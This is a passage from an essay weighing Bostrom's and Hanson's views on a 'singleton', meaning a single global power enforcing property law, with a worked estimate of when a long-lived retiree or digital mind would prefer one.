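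Even if everyone agreed to call a universal property law a singleton, Hanson and Bostrom would still disagree about how it comes about and how much it should do. Hanson thinks strong agents maintain the law because they need it themselves, and weak owners benefit as long as the strong fear the precedent that robbing them would set. Bostrom thinks competition keeps producing agents who would gain by changing the law, so the law must be able to restrain them before they grow strong enough to change it. He lists enforcing property rights as only one of a singleton's tools, along with subsidies, limits on what fitness-maximizers may own, and bans on creating dangerous minds. Hanson's modest law, if it lasts, is enough for someone who wants only to survive, but keeping eudaemonic life's share also requires the power to tax.

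### When the protector takes the property

A power that can limit what fitness-maximizers own can do the same to retirees. Bostrom warns that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly run state today may lose ground to others, face invasion, or learn from its neighbours. Some of its people can also leave, whereas nobody could flee from a singleton. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, well over 100,000 French Protestants fled to Prussia, England, the Netherlands and elsewhere, although he had forbidden them to go and took the property they left behind.

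A singleton's rule might also never end. Surveillance and control over minds could let it stop all challenges before they began. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that a global totalitarian government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation would make it more stable. Even a well-meaning singleton might decay, since without competitors nobody would notice how badly it worked.

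Whether a retiree should want a singleton depends partly on how long she expects to live. Suppose that in a world of many powers, there is a 0.1 percent chance each year of a disaster that destroys all her property, wherever she holds it. Suppose also that a singleton would remove this danger for good, but has a 20 percent chance of permanently taking her property itself. With the singleton, she has an 80 percent chance of keeping her property over any period. Without it, by the earlier survival formula, her chance stays above 80 percent for about 220 years. On these figures, someone who expects to live another 30 years should reject the singleton, and a digital mind that plans for millennia should accept it. Nobody knows the real figures, and a tenfold error in the yearly risk would move the break-even point from 220 years to about 22 or 2,200.

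The two could therefore disagree about a singleton even if they trusted it equally. They might both prefer a weaker one that guaranteed property titles and safety and left most other matters to separate societies. Bostrom thinks a good singleton might deliberately keep societies varied, so that people could see when their own was failing. But it would have the power to abolish that variety.
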